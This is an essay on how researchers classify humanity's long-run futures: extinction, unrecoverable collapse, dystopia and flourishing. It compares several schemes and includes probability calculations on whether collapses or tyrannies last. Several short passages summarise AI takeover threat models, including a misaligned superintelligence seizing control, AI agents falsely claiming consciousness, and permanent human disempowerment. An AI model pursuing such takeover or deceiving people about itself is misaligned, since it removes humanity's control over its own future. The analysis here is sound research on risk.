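# Collapse, dystopia and flourishing as categories for humanity's long-run future

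## What does a typology of existential-risk futures sort?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will either die out early or permanently lose most of what its future could have held. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, dates the study of such risks as a single subject to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier writers had mostly worried about one danger at a time, such as comets, radioactive fallout, overpopulation or nuclear winter. Once people began to study the dangers together, they needed a way to sort them, and they have usually done so with a short list of ways the long-run future might turn out: humanity goes extinct, civilisation collapses, an inescapable dystopia sets in, or things go well. Such a scheme is a typology, a set of named kinds with rules for putting cases into them.

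### What counts as existential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies harms by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them irreversibly so that they lose most of their chance of the life they aspire to. Among personal harms, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local harms, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

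In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) extended the scope of his 2002 grid to include future generations. A risk is now existential if it would bring death, or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, to all or almost all of the generations to come. He also specified that extinction must be "premature". A humanity that makes good use of its opportunities over billions of years and dies out when the stars do has not suffered an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom calls that outcome a success. The potential at stake is now potential for "desirable" development, which is a value judgement, so people can disagree about how to apply the definition. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its biology, so it would not in itself be a catastrophe if our descendants no longer belonged to our species.

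An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe will happen, and that chance depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later showed that this was impossible, but nobody could be sure at the time, so Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk.

Why not simply talk about extinction? The answer depends on where one locates the loss. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, Parfit believed, see the larger gap between peace and the 99% war. He saw a far larger one between the 99% war and the total war, because only the total war cancels all the history that would have followed. Bostrom puts a conservative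 number on that history. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, and take a life as roughly a century:

$$\frac{10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years}}{10^2 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16} \text{ lives}$$

If extinction is terrible mainly because it destroys a future of that size, then anything else that destroys most of the future's value is terrible for the same reason. That value is lost if the survivors of a catastrophe never recover, or if a permanent regime allows people only a small fraction of what they could have had. This is the whole case for the wider concept. It assumes that the value of lives adds up and that it makes no difference when they are lived, which Bostrom openly adopts as a simplification. He thinks other ethical views also give reasons to prevent existential catastrophe, though perhaps weaker ones.

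The demand for permanence has some uncomfortable results. Bostrom classes a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable harms. *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since it excludes planetary-scale suffering whenever humanity recovers. Bostrom had already written that an endurable disaster is neither acceptable nor minor, which partly answers the objection. The word "existential" describes how long the damage lasts and how much of the future is lost, not how much people suffer. It is still fair to worry that a field organised around permanence will end up neglecting everything else, and no definition can settle whether it will.

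Owen Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher Toby Ord found a different fault in Bostrom's definition in 2015. Beard and Torres report that the pair had in mind a global totalitarian state that oppresses everyone for a time and then falls, leaving humanity free to carry on. This does not count under Bostrom's definition because nothing permanent has happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed that an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the chance of a very good future drops from 80% to 10% when the regime takes power, and the other futures are worth next to nothing. The takeover then removes seven eighths of the expected value, so it is a catastrophe even if the regime later falls by luck. People can apply this definition at the time, without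 waiting to see whether the loss is permanent. But Beard and Torres still regard Bostrom's wording as perhaps the most canonical, and most outcome schemes presuppose something close to it.

### Hazard, pathway and outcome

One can classify catastrophes by their hazard, pathway or outcome. The hazard is what starts the harm, such as a pandemic, a war or an asteroid. The pathway is how the harm grows and gets past people's defences. The outcome is the lasting condition in which the catastrophe leaves the world.

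In the short forum note *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms*, Michael Aird explicitly distinguishes classifications by pathway, hazard and outcome. He collects only pathway schemes. He leaves out classifications by hazard, such as "AI risk" and "biorisk" or natural and man-made, and classifications by outcome, such as Ord's division of catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

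Early researchers in the field focused on hazards. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", after the medical word for the study of causes. A researcher takes a trigger, such as a nuclear conflict, traces the chain from burning cities to soot in the stratosphere to famine, and looks for a link to break. The method suits dangers that have only a few causal chains, each simple enough to model. It works less well where many causes interact, and more recent researchers have turned towards vulnerability (how easily a society breaks) and exposure (how much of it a hazard could reach).

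Bostrom's 2002 paper combines two of these ways of sorting. Its four main categories are outcomes, but the entries under each are mostly hazards. The same hazard can lead to different outcomes, so a badly programmed superintelligence appears twice, once killing everyone and once taking over a world that continues under its faulty goals. Nuclear war, too, might exterminate humanity or only wreck a civilisation that then never recovers.

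### One pandemic, three endings

An engineered pandemic shows this well. Bostrom imagines a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic who builds a virus with a long latency and a high death rate. He also points out that malice isn't needed. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain with 100% mortality, and 50% even in vaccinated animals. If somebody released a human virus of that kind, the same hazard could lead to different outcomes.

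| How the harm spreads | What lasts | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| The virus reaches every inhabited place before the first carriers fall ill, and no refuge holds | Extinction | Yes |
| Most people die; power, food supply and medicine fail; scattered survivors rebuild industry some centuries later | Whatever the rebuilt civilisation becomes | Not on this account alone |
| Governments stop the virus with tracking, quarantine and a single emergency authority, which keeps its powers afterwards | Emergency rule that nobody ever lifts | Yes, if it is truly permanent and forecloses enough |

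The death toll is a poor guide to the last column. A plague can kill billions without meeting the definition, and one that kills comparatively few can meet it because of what the survivors built to fight it. Many people will find this perverse, but it follows from measuring the loss by its effect on humanity's future.

A collapse followed by recovery is a stage that the world passes through. Aird suggests that one could sort risks by whether they include a distinct collapse stage, which would classify them by pathway. But "collapse" also appears in lists of outcomes, where it can only mean a collapse without recovery. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who lists "collapse" as a final condition should explain why recovery fails.

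The virus itself matters little to the emergency regime, which arises from the defence against the outbreak. A war might have produced the same authority. Bostrom sees the general danger. He writes in a note that coordination strong enough to watch the whole population of the world would create serious existential risks of its own unless it came with adequate safeguards, since a repressive regime might inherit it. He adds that universal surveillance and chemical control of the brain might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. However, nobody living under it in its tenth year could observe that it will never end, so calling it existential at that point is a prediction.

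### Typology, scenario and forecast

Each row of the table is a scenario, an account of one way events might go, however unlikely. A forecast assigns a probability to an outcome, while a typology only supplies the categories that scenarios belong to. For example, "unrecoverable dystopia" is a category, the story of the virus and the emergency authority is a scenario in that category, and "there is a 2% chance of such a dystopia by 2100" would be a forecast (the figure is made up).

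It's easy to move from accepting a set of categories to accepting claims about likelihood, partly because the founding paper contains both. Bostrom sets out four categories, fills them with scenarios, ranks the scenarios roughly by likelihood, and then gives a "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. A reader who finds the categories sensible has no reason yet to accept the 25%, because the two claims need separate evidence.

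A forecast does depend on a typology, because it has to specify which outcomes it covers. Bostrom's 25% covers every kind of existential disaster and has no time limit. An informal poll of mainly academic experts, which he cites in his 2013 paper, gave a median of 19% for human extinction before the end of this century and did not cover dystopias. According to Beard and Torres, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at perhaps 50%, which presumably counts a collapse as a failure even if civilisation later recovers. The differences between these figures may partly reflect disagreement about how dangerous the world is, but the forecasters were estimating different things, and nobody can tell how far they disagree until the categories match.

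### Four tests for a scheme

The categories should not overlap, and they should cover every case. Bostrom describes a "direct" way to estimate humanity's chances by listing the ways to fail, giving each a probability $p_i$, and subtracting the total from one. This calculation counts some failures twice if the categories overlap and misses others if the list is incomplete.

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - \sum_i p_i$$

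The formula holds only if no failure appears under two headings and none is missing. Mixing hazards and outcomes in one list can easily lead to double counting. Suppose the list gives "engineered pandemic" a 5% chance and "permanent dictatorship" a 5% chance, and both entries include the same 2% chance of a dictatorship that grows out of a pandemic. The sum is 10%, but the true chance of failure is 8%. A missing category makes the future look safer than it is.

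Bostrom deals with gaps by including an entry for "something unforeseen" in each of his four lists. These entries cover causes nobody has thought of, but they provide very little information. What a scheme needs to cover also depends on what it is meant to sort. A list of existential catastrophes can leave out the pandemic followed by recovery, but a scheme meant to divide all possible futures must include it.

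A third test is whether two users would place the same case in the same category. Outcome schemes are weakest on this test. Bostrom says that two of the four classes in his revised scheme rest on purely descriptive criteria, while the other two are normative and require a judgment of how good a future is against how good it could have been. If the subjects of the emergency regime were healthy, well fed and constantly watched, two people could agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about whether it is a dismal waste of human potential or a tolerable sacrifice for safety. In the 2002 version, Bostrom had conceded that nobody can fully identify the members of one of his categories without knowing what is desirable. Even descriptive terms leave doubtful cases. A footnote in that version discusses a faulty superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and its category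 depends on whether the machine itself counts as an advanced successor to humanity.

Finally, a future's category should be relevant to a decision. Bostrom refers readers to *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) for general advice on classifying risks. Morgan and colleagues point out that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that the grouping involves value choices which can change the ranking. They think most organisations will do best to start from initiating events or environmental loadings and then adjust. Relevance to decisions can conflict with complete coverage. Bostrom includes one of his four classes, the ruin of a civilisation that had already matured well, "for completeness", but says that nobody today needs to worry about it in practice.

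Classifying the pandemic by its hazard is enough to justify measures that stop the virus from getting out, since those help against all three endings. The monitoring, stockpiled antidotes and rehearsed quarantines that Bostrom recommends would help against extinction and collapse. They do much less against permanent emergency rule, and the quarantine powers could even make it easier to establish. A legislator worried about that outcome would want the powers to expire on a fixed date.

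## How have researchers divided the possible outcomes?

Bostrom has published two classifications of existential catastrophe, both of which sort futures first by how far technology advances and then by how well things go. Other researchers start from what humanity loses, or from whether civilisation grows or shrinks. They often reuse the same terms, which makes the schemes look more alike than they are.

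### Bostrom: how far technology gets

In 2002 Bostrom named four kinds of existential catastrophe. A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth. In a crunch, people live on but can never develop into "posthumanity". In a shriek, they become posthuman but achieve only a very narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have almost entirely disappeared.

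Posthumanity is an odd basis for a theory of catastrophe. It is roughly what people would become if they were transformed by technologies such as superintelligent machines, radical life extension and "uploading" (copying a mind from a brain into a computer). The choice is easier to understand given that Beard and Torres describe the field's first wave as explicitly transhumanist, meaning that its members hoped to use technology to go beyond the species' biological limits. Using posthumanity as the threshold puts very different worlds in the same category, the crunch. One is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, Bostrom's example of a world government that halts progress for good, where citizens are mostly content. Another is a world of primitive survivors who cannot rebuild because their ancestors used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals.

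Nick Bostrom's "shrieks" include an uploaded mind that keeps making itself more intelligent until it can stop everyone else from following. One of his "whimpers" is a race to colonise space, won by the replicators that put all their resources into sending out more probes.

The definitions of bangs and crunches leave a gap between them. If a collapsed society lingers for five thousand years and then dies out, the outcome isn't a bang, because the end wasn't sudden, and it doesn't quite fit the definition of a crunch, which requires human life to continue.

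The 2013 scheme closes this gap, because extinction no longer has to be sudden. Bostrom also replaces posthumanity with "technological maturity", by which he means capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could, for example, settle space with self-replicating probes. It need not actually do so, as long as it could develop the means quickly and easily if it chose. The four new classes are:

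- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It may collapse and never recover, level off on a plateau, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so that it achieves only a small part of the value it could have had.
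- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later.

Flawed realisation has two versions. In the "unconsummated" version, humanity never puts its technology to good use. Machines might replace biological minds and turn out to have no consciousness, or there might be vast numbers of minds far less happy than they could have been. In the "ephemeral" version, things start well but cannot last, perhaps because humanity splinters into factions that can never reunite. The outcomes formerly called whimpers are now split between flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. A wasteful colonisation race is an ephemeral realisation, because the flaw was there when the civilisation matured, while conquest by hostile aliens is a subsequent ruination.

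The boundary between Bostrom's classes of extinction and stagnation is blurry. Earth will probably become uninhabitable in about a billion years, and he remarks in a note that a stagnant humanity might not outlive the planet. Humanity would then have died out before reaching maturity, which is how he defines extinction. He also describes recurrent collapse, one of his kinds of stagnation, as a very long series of cycles that ends in extinction. The difference between the two classes therefore depends on how long humanity survives, and he sets no figure for that. The classes aren't strictly exclusive, though this hardly matters in practice, because extinction next century is easy to distinguish from extinction in a billion years.

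### Ord: what humanity is stuck with

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts catastrophes by which aspects of the future become fixed, without using a technological threshold. He writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The result is extinction if no humans remain, an unrecoverable collapse if humans survive without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia if civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value.

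In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. His example of dystopia was a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and forces everyone into extremely constrained lives. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse must be both global and irreversible to count as an existential catastrophe.

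Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, an undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants, an enforced dystopia is one that some want, and a desired dystopia is one that most want.

The familiar dystopias are enforced ones. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional example, and the entry cites North Korea as an arguable example on a local scale. It is harder to see how a world that nobody wants could survive. The entry borrows an answer from the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines a society with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Refusing to join in the killing breaks the second rule, so it also carries the death penalty. Each person therefore does best by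 obeying as long as the others do, even though everyone hates the arrangement. Overuse of a shared resource is a more realistic example with a similar structure.

The entry's example of a desired dystopia also comes from Bostrom. People gradually hand over their affairs to uploads or AI agents, which may insist that they are conscious and that their lives are worth living. If these claims are false, the society could look brilliant while containing nobody whose welfare matters.

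This subdivision is useful because different things sustain each kind of dystopia. The citizens of the electric-shock society would need a way to all stop at once. Under a tyranny, opponents would have to defeat the people who benefit from it. In a desired dystopia there may be no opponents, so anyone who hoped to prevent it would have to act before it arrived.

### Baum and colleagues: the shape of the curve

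Bostrom and Ord both list ways to fail, so a good future is whatever remains. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, try to cover the good futures too. They define a trajectory as civilisation's path over the entire period in which it could continue to exist, and picture it as a curve over time. In a status quo trajectory, the curve stays roughly level. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm civilisation and the curve falls. A technological transformation trajectory begins with a radical breakthrough that puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, civilisation spreads beyond its home planet.

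Baum and colleagues deliberately leave the curve's vertical axis unlabelled. It could show population or economic output, and they note that the choice depends partly on ethics. Someone who cares about total welfare will want to track the number of people, someone who cares about average welfare has less reason to, and someone who cares most about the worst-off will want to track inequality. Over a million years, even "population" may stop making sense if whatever runs civilisation by then is not human. Baum and colleagues therefore count any civilisation that traces back to the people alive now as human.

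"Status quo" is a loose category. Baum and colleagues cite United Nations projections that put the population in 2100 between roughly 9.5 and 13.5 billion, with 95% probability, and they count the whole range as status quo. They concede that the category's boundary is "fuzzy and debatable", since ordinary trends can make the world unrecognisable after enough centuries. They also think a status quo trajectory is unlikely to last into the distant future. They allow a future to belong to more than one class, since a technological breakthrough, for instance, might lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space.

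Their catastrophe category is much wider than existential catastrophe because it includes any event that causes significant harm. A plague that made industrial civilisation collapse for three centuries would count, even if everything went well afterwards.

### Five futures in four schemes

The table places five futures in each scheme. It assumes that each future is permanent, because whether a collapse or a tyranny would last is a separate question. Some of the placements come from the original sources. For example, Bostrom lists engineered viruses under "bangs". The rest are based on the published definitions.

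| The future | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction | Catastrophe |
| Survivors of a collapse farm for ever and never regain industry | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecoverable collapse, if farming villages don't count as civilisation | Catastrophe |
| A world tyranny that nobody can overthrow | Crunch if it prevents posthumanity, shriek if it rules over it | Permanent stagnation if it prevents technological maturity, flawed realisation if it rules over it | Enforced dystopia | Depends on the measure: perhaps status quo by population, catastrophe by freedom |
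| A comfortable stagnation that everyone endorses | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Desired dystopia, or no catastrophe at all | Status quo |
| A spacefaring civilisation full of suffering | Shriek, or whimper if it slid into that state | Flawed realisation, or subsequent ruination if it began well | Dystopia; the kind depends on who wants it | Astronomical |

Researchers agree that the pandemic is a disaster of the worst kind and disagree only about what else belongs in that category. Bostrom and Ord give extinction a class of its own. Baum and colleagues group it with collapse because humanity's trajectory falls in both. This grouping obscures the distinction that mattered most to Parfit, between a disaster that leaves survivors and one that leaves none. Baum and colleagues have to reintroduce that distinction when they discuss what to do, and under one ethical view that they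 use for illustration, they list preventing extinction and preventing a permanent loss of advanced civilisation as separate candidate priorities.

The schemes differ most plainly on collapse. Bostrom groups it with stagnation, because neither a permanent farming society nor a comfortable society that has stopped advancing will ever reach technological maturity. Baum and colleagues group it with extinction, and Ord makes it a separate category. The farming society may not fit Ord's category, though, because he describes a world without civilisation and gives foragers as his example. A farming world could have towns, courts, temples and libraries, as ancient Egypt did, and many historians would call that a civilisation. If it is one, the only category of Ord's left for it is dystopia, which would require its condition to be terrible. Calling any permanent loss of industry a collapse avoids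 this problem by convention.

Bostrom's 2002 scheme lists an intolerant world government twice, as a crunch and as a shriek, and his 2013 scheme has the same split. The distinction has some value because the two regimes would probably arise in different ways, even though a prisoner of either would not notice which category it was in. The crunch is a regime that permanently suppresses technology, while the shriek might begin with a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. Someone trying to prevent the shriek would watch the people building superintelligence, and might have little reason to watch a religious or ecological movement that opposes building it.

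The comfortable stagnation is the hardest case, and arithmetic explains much of the disagreement. The conservative estimate of humanity's potential on Earth came to 10<sup>16</sup> lives. A comfortable world that stays on Earth and lasts could reach that figure in full. But Bostrom also gives a lower bound for what biological humans could achieve if they spread through the accessible universe, which is 10<sup>34</sup> years of life, or about 10<sup>32</sup> lives of a century each. Against that benchmark, the comfortable world achieves

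$$\frac{10^{16}}{10^{32}} = 10^{-16}$$

of what was possible. So on the Earthbound estimate nothing need be missing, at least in numbers, while on the cosmic estimate practically everything is. Bostrom defines permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, but his reason for calling it a catastrophe is that mature technology could plausibly be used to create astronomical numbers of extremely good lives. A reader who doesn't think that those unlived lives count as a loss can accept the description and deny the catastrophe.

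Ord's wording doesn't settle whether a comfortable world that falls far short of its potential is a dystopia. "Terrible" is a strange word for a world whose inhabitants are healthy and satisfied. Yet the EA Forum entry suggests that classical utilitarians, who measure a world by its total happiness, could count even a permanent world of universal privilege as a dystopia. Everyone in it would live as well as the luckiest citizens of today's richest countries, but most of the attainable value would still be missing. Baum and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their label, "status quo", is neutral, but for the same reason it doesn't indicate whether the comfortable world is worth avoiding.

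Every scheme groups a spacefaring civilisation full of suffering with very different futures. Baum and colleagues class it as an astronomical trajectory, along with a galaxy of happy people. Bostrom would call it a flawed realisation, a class he defines by how little of the possible value humanity achieves. That class also includes futures whose minds are merely much less happy than they might have been, whereas a world of torment has negative value. This is a serious omission, because extinction would be better than a future worse than an empty universe, but not better than one that is only disappointing. Bostrom did write in 2002 that a world shaped by one selfish upload might be "worse than worthless", and in 2013 that his scale of severity could be extended to "hellish", for states much worse than death, but he chose not to pursue this extension. Ord's phrase "little or no value" has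 the same weakness if taken literally.

### Why the lists cannot simply be merged

These categories are hard to combine into one list because Baum and colleagues classify the path civilisation takes, whereas Ord's distinction between dystopia and success concerns the value of the condition it ends up in. The path doesn't determine that value, and the value doesn't determine the path.

A toy calculation makes this clearer. Let $N(t)$ be the number of people alive in year $t$, let $w$ be the value of an average year of life, and suppose that $w$ never changes. If value simply adds up, the total value of the future from now until the end at time $T$ is

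$$V = w\int_0^T N(t)\,dt$$

Suppose that the population $N(t)$ rises for billions of years as people settle one star after another. Baum and colleagues would put the futures with $w$ equal to plus one and minus one in the same class, because their population curves are identical. Ord would have to separate them, because $V$ is enormously good in the first and enormously bad in the second. Conversely, a tyranny over a miserable, dwindling population and a tyranny over a miserable, growing one are both dystopias, even though their population curves go in opposite directions.

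Even the value of a future that continues the status quo is open to dispute. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of which had suffered in factory farms. They suggest that if animal welfare counts, the total value of the present world may already be negative, which would make continuing the status quo a bad outcome. They add that meat grown without animals could change this.

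The classifications also differ in how they treat a long delay before recovery. If civilisation collapsed, spent ten thousand years in poverty, recovered, and then settled the galaxy, Baum and colleagues would call this both a catastrophe trajectory and an astronomical one. Bostrom would not count it as an existential catastrophe, because he cares about the total value achieved over the remaining life of the universe. By his standards, a delay of several million years is "brief".

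One could label every future by both its shape and its value. Four shapes and three grades of value (good, negligible, worse than nothing) make twelve combinations. These would still omit Bostrom's threshold of technological maturity, which is neither a shape nor a value, since a civilisation can be miserable after reaching it or content without it. A full description therefore needs at least three labels, and a single list of four categories has to leave out some of the differences.

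### Two schemes built around AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, organise futures around transformative AI, meaning systems that could do every economically valuable task better than people. Their scenarios depend on whether such AI arrives, whether it takes over the world's main decisions, and whether its goals fit human flourishing. If the goals fit, the result is "cornucopia", a fully automated economy that grows very fast and serves human welfare. If they don't, humanity may die out, either at once or later, when a risk that has built up unnoticed is realised or the AI gains a new capability.

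The date of extinction matters to Growiec and Prettner because, as economists, they want to know how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for growth, and a century of abundance before extinction has value in that calculation. None of the older schemes divides extinction by date. Growiec and Prettner explain that p(doom) typically refers to the probability of human extinction within this century, but they also use "AI doom" more broadly, for extinction "or other catastrophic outcomes".

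Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between outcomes much more strictly. They complain that people in public debate group mass death, the collapse of states, extinction and loss of control together. By their definition, humanity is not yet extinct if a group of survivors remains, even one too small to reproduce, though it may soon be. Like Bostrom, they count a collapse as existential only if it is irreversible.

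They end up with three permanent endpoints, which are biological extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Disempowerment means that people lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with every realistic way of getting it back. They might remain numerous and rich. The existential event is the union of the three:

$$E = E_{\text{bio}} \cup E_{\text{civ}} \cup E_{\text{agency}}$$

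The endpoints can overlap. If the last survivors lived as foragers on a planet that machines controlled, civilisation would have collapsed and people would also have lost their power. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their list isn't exhaustive, and the table includes futures that it may not cover. If humans run the spacefaring civilisation full of suffering, none of the three endpoints applies, because people are alive, in charge and technologically advanced. The world tyranny is also hard to classify, because the tyrant is human and has plenty of influence, but the paper doesn't specify how influence has to be distributed before humanity counts as having it.

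The same world can also have opposite labels in the two AI papers. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, but their best case is still a takeover by a perfectly benevolent AI. People in that world would be enormously wealthy and would never again decide anything important. Sienicki and Sienicki could call this permanent disempowerment, and therefore an existential catastrophe, if people lost enough influence to curtail humanity's potential. They admit that calling it a catastrophe involves a judgement about which forms of influence matter. The disagreement is over whether a future can be good for people if something else controls it well on their behalf.

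## When would a collapse or a dystopia be permanent?

The comparison of the schemes rested on the assumption that every collapse and every tyranny would last. That assumption needs an argument, because most terrible periods in history have ended. The two cases need different evidence, since a collapse lasts only if survivors keep failing to rebuild, while a dystopia usually has rulers who work to preserve it.

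### How small the chance of an ending must be

Suppose a condition has the same chance, $h$, of ending in every century. The chance that it lasts $T$ centuries is

$$P(\text{lasts } T \text{ centuries}) = (1-h)^T$$

With an $h$ of 1% per century, a regime would almost certainly end within a million years, even though 99 out of 100 such regimes would outlast a century.

| Chance of ending per century ($h$) | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
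|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 2 in 10<sup>44</sup> |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.007% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% |

To have even odds of lasting a million years, a condition needs an $h$ of about 0.007%, or one chance in 14,000 of ending per century. Nobody could confirm such a figure by watching, because a thousand years of stability would barely help an observer tell it from a much higher one. A regime with an $h$ of 1% has a 90% chance of reaching its thousandth year, compared with 99.9% for a regime with an $h$ of 0.007%.

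The formula treats $h$ as fixed, though a regime might become safer or more fragile as it ages. If its chance of falling starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance that it never falls at all is

$$(1-0.1)(1-0.05)(1-0.025)\cdots \approx 0.81$$

If the risk of collapse stayed at 10% per century, the same regime would have only a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years. A risk that rose with the regime's age, perhaps because the soil eroded or officials grew corrupt, would shorten its life.

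Uncertainty about $h$ matters just as much. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a regime's $h$ is 1%, but gives a 10% chance to a mechanism that lowers it to 0.001%. The regime's chance of lasting a million years is the weighted average of the survival probabilities in the two cases, which is about 9%, practically all of it from the 10% case. Averaging the two values of $h$ first would give about 0.9%, and at that rate the regime would have almost no chance of lasting that long. The main dispute is therefore over whether anything could push $h$ down to a few thousandths of a percent, and how seriously to take the proposed mechanisms, rather than over whether $h$ is typically low.

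Whether a dystopia is permanent also depends on what has to last. A dictator, his party, the form of government and the population's misery could all end at different times, and only the misery makes the world a dystopia.

### Would survivors rebuild?

For a collapse, $h$ is the chance that the survivors regain industry in a given century. They have a great deal of time. Even with a chance of 0.1% per century they would almost certainly succeed within a million years, provided they didn't die out first. If $e$ is the chance of extinction per century and both numbers are small and steady, then

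$$P(\text{recovery before extinction}) \approx \frac{h}{h+e}$$

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an $e$ of about 0.01%. With an $h$ of 0.1%, humanity recovers first in 91% of cases. The odds drop to even only when $h$ is as low as $e$. Survivors without industry might be more vulnerable than a typical mammal, or less vulnerable because they would have fire, clothing and language. Either way, an obstacle that delays recovery for a few thousand years makes little difference, so anyone who expects a permanent collapse has to point to an obstacle that wouldn't go away with time.

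Few people have studied the question. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its introduction to the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) that no university has a department for it, and that Rodriguez, a researcher, may have spent more time on it than anyone. Much of the evidence therefore consists of one person's estimates, based on historical cases and on what survivors would need.

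In a 2020 post on the EA Forum, Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, setting aside cases where extinction follows a second catastrophe or a long stagnation. She is optimistic on this narrower question. According to Wiblin and Harris, her reasons are that catastrophes do uneven damage, leaving some regions largely unaffected, and that as few as 300 survivors could potentially restore the population.

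Having many separate groups also makes extinction less likely. If survivors live in 80 isolated groups and each has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is $0.9^{80}$, or about 1 in 4,600. This calculation holds only if the groups' fates are independent. Years of darkness after a nuclear war would hit every group at once, and a danger bad enough to kill one group could easily kill the rest. The optimistic case therefore depends more on the variety of places where people live than on the number of groups.

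Rodriguez discussed stagnation in a second EA Forum post, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), now labelled "outdated research". Survivors who had lost everything would have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would develop it again. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so nobody knows whether it was likely or lucky.

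The survivors would begin with things their ancestors lacked. Early farmers, for instance, needed thousands of years to develop maize from a wild grass whose ears carry only a few hard kernels. Survivors would inherit the improved plant, though much of today's seed is hybrid and loses vigour when farmers replant it. Ruined cities would contain more refined metal than any mine. Rodriguez also considers knowledge, institutions, cultural norms and the "demonstration effect", meaning that people who have seen or heard of an electric motor know that it's worth trying to build one. She concludes that a second industrialisation is achievable but might take significantly longer than the first.

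In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also expects civilisation to recover from a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. Today that would leave about 80 million, which is within the range of estimates for the world's population three thousand years ago. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, has been more worried. In a 2019 article for BBC Future, he compared civilisation to a badly built ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb. A farming village in the ancient world could go on farming after its empire fell, but most people now couldn't feed themselves if the shops closed, so a collapse would do more harm and leave survivors with less to fall back on.

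Kemp's ladder comparison is a good argument for expecting enormous numbers of deaths. It is a weaker argument for permanence, because the survivors' descendants would be farming again within a few generations, and after that the lost rungs would affect only how quickly they recovered. Losing books would also slow recovery without preventing it, since people can rediscover what was in them.

Coal takes many millions of years to form, and MacAskill regards the burning of easily reached fossil fuels as a serious threat to recovery. He recommends leaving some in the ground, partly as insurance. Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, but a second industrial revolution might have to rely on charcoal, water power and scrap. Brazil still makes iron with charcoal, so coal isn't essential for that, but producing charcoal takes land that could grow food. Industry would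 probably develop more slowly and on a smaller scale, and whether it could ever grow beyond that is probably the largest uncertainty in the argument about recovery.

Damage to the climate seems less likely to make a collapse permanent. Soot from burning cities would clear within years or decades. Warming from carbon dioxide could make farming harder in many of the places where survivors lived, but it too would fade over many thousands of years.

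Repeated collapse could be worse than any of these obstacles taken singly. Let $s$ be the chance that an industrial civilisation gets past the period in which it can destroy itself, and $r$ the chance that people recover after each collapse. The chance $S$ that humanity eventually reaches safety satisfies

$$S = s + (1-s)\,r\,S \quad\text{so}\quad S = \frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,r}$$

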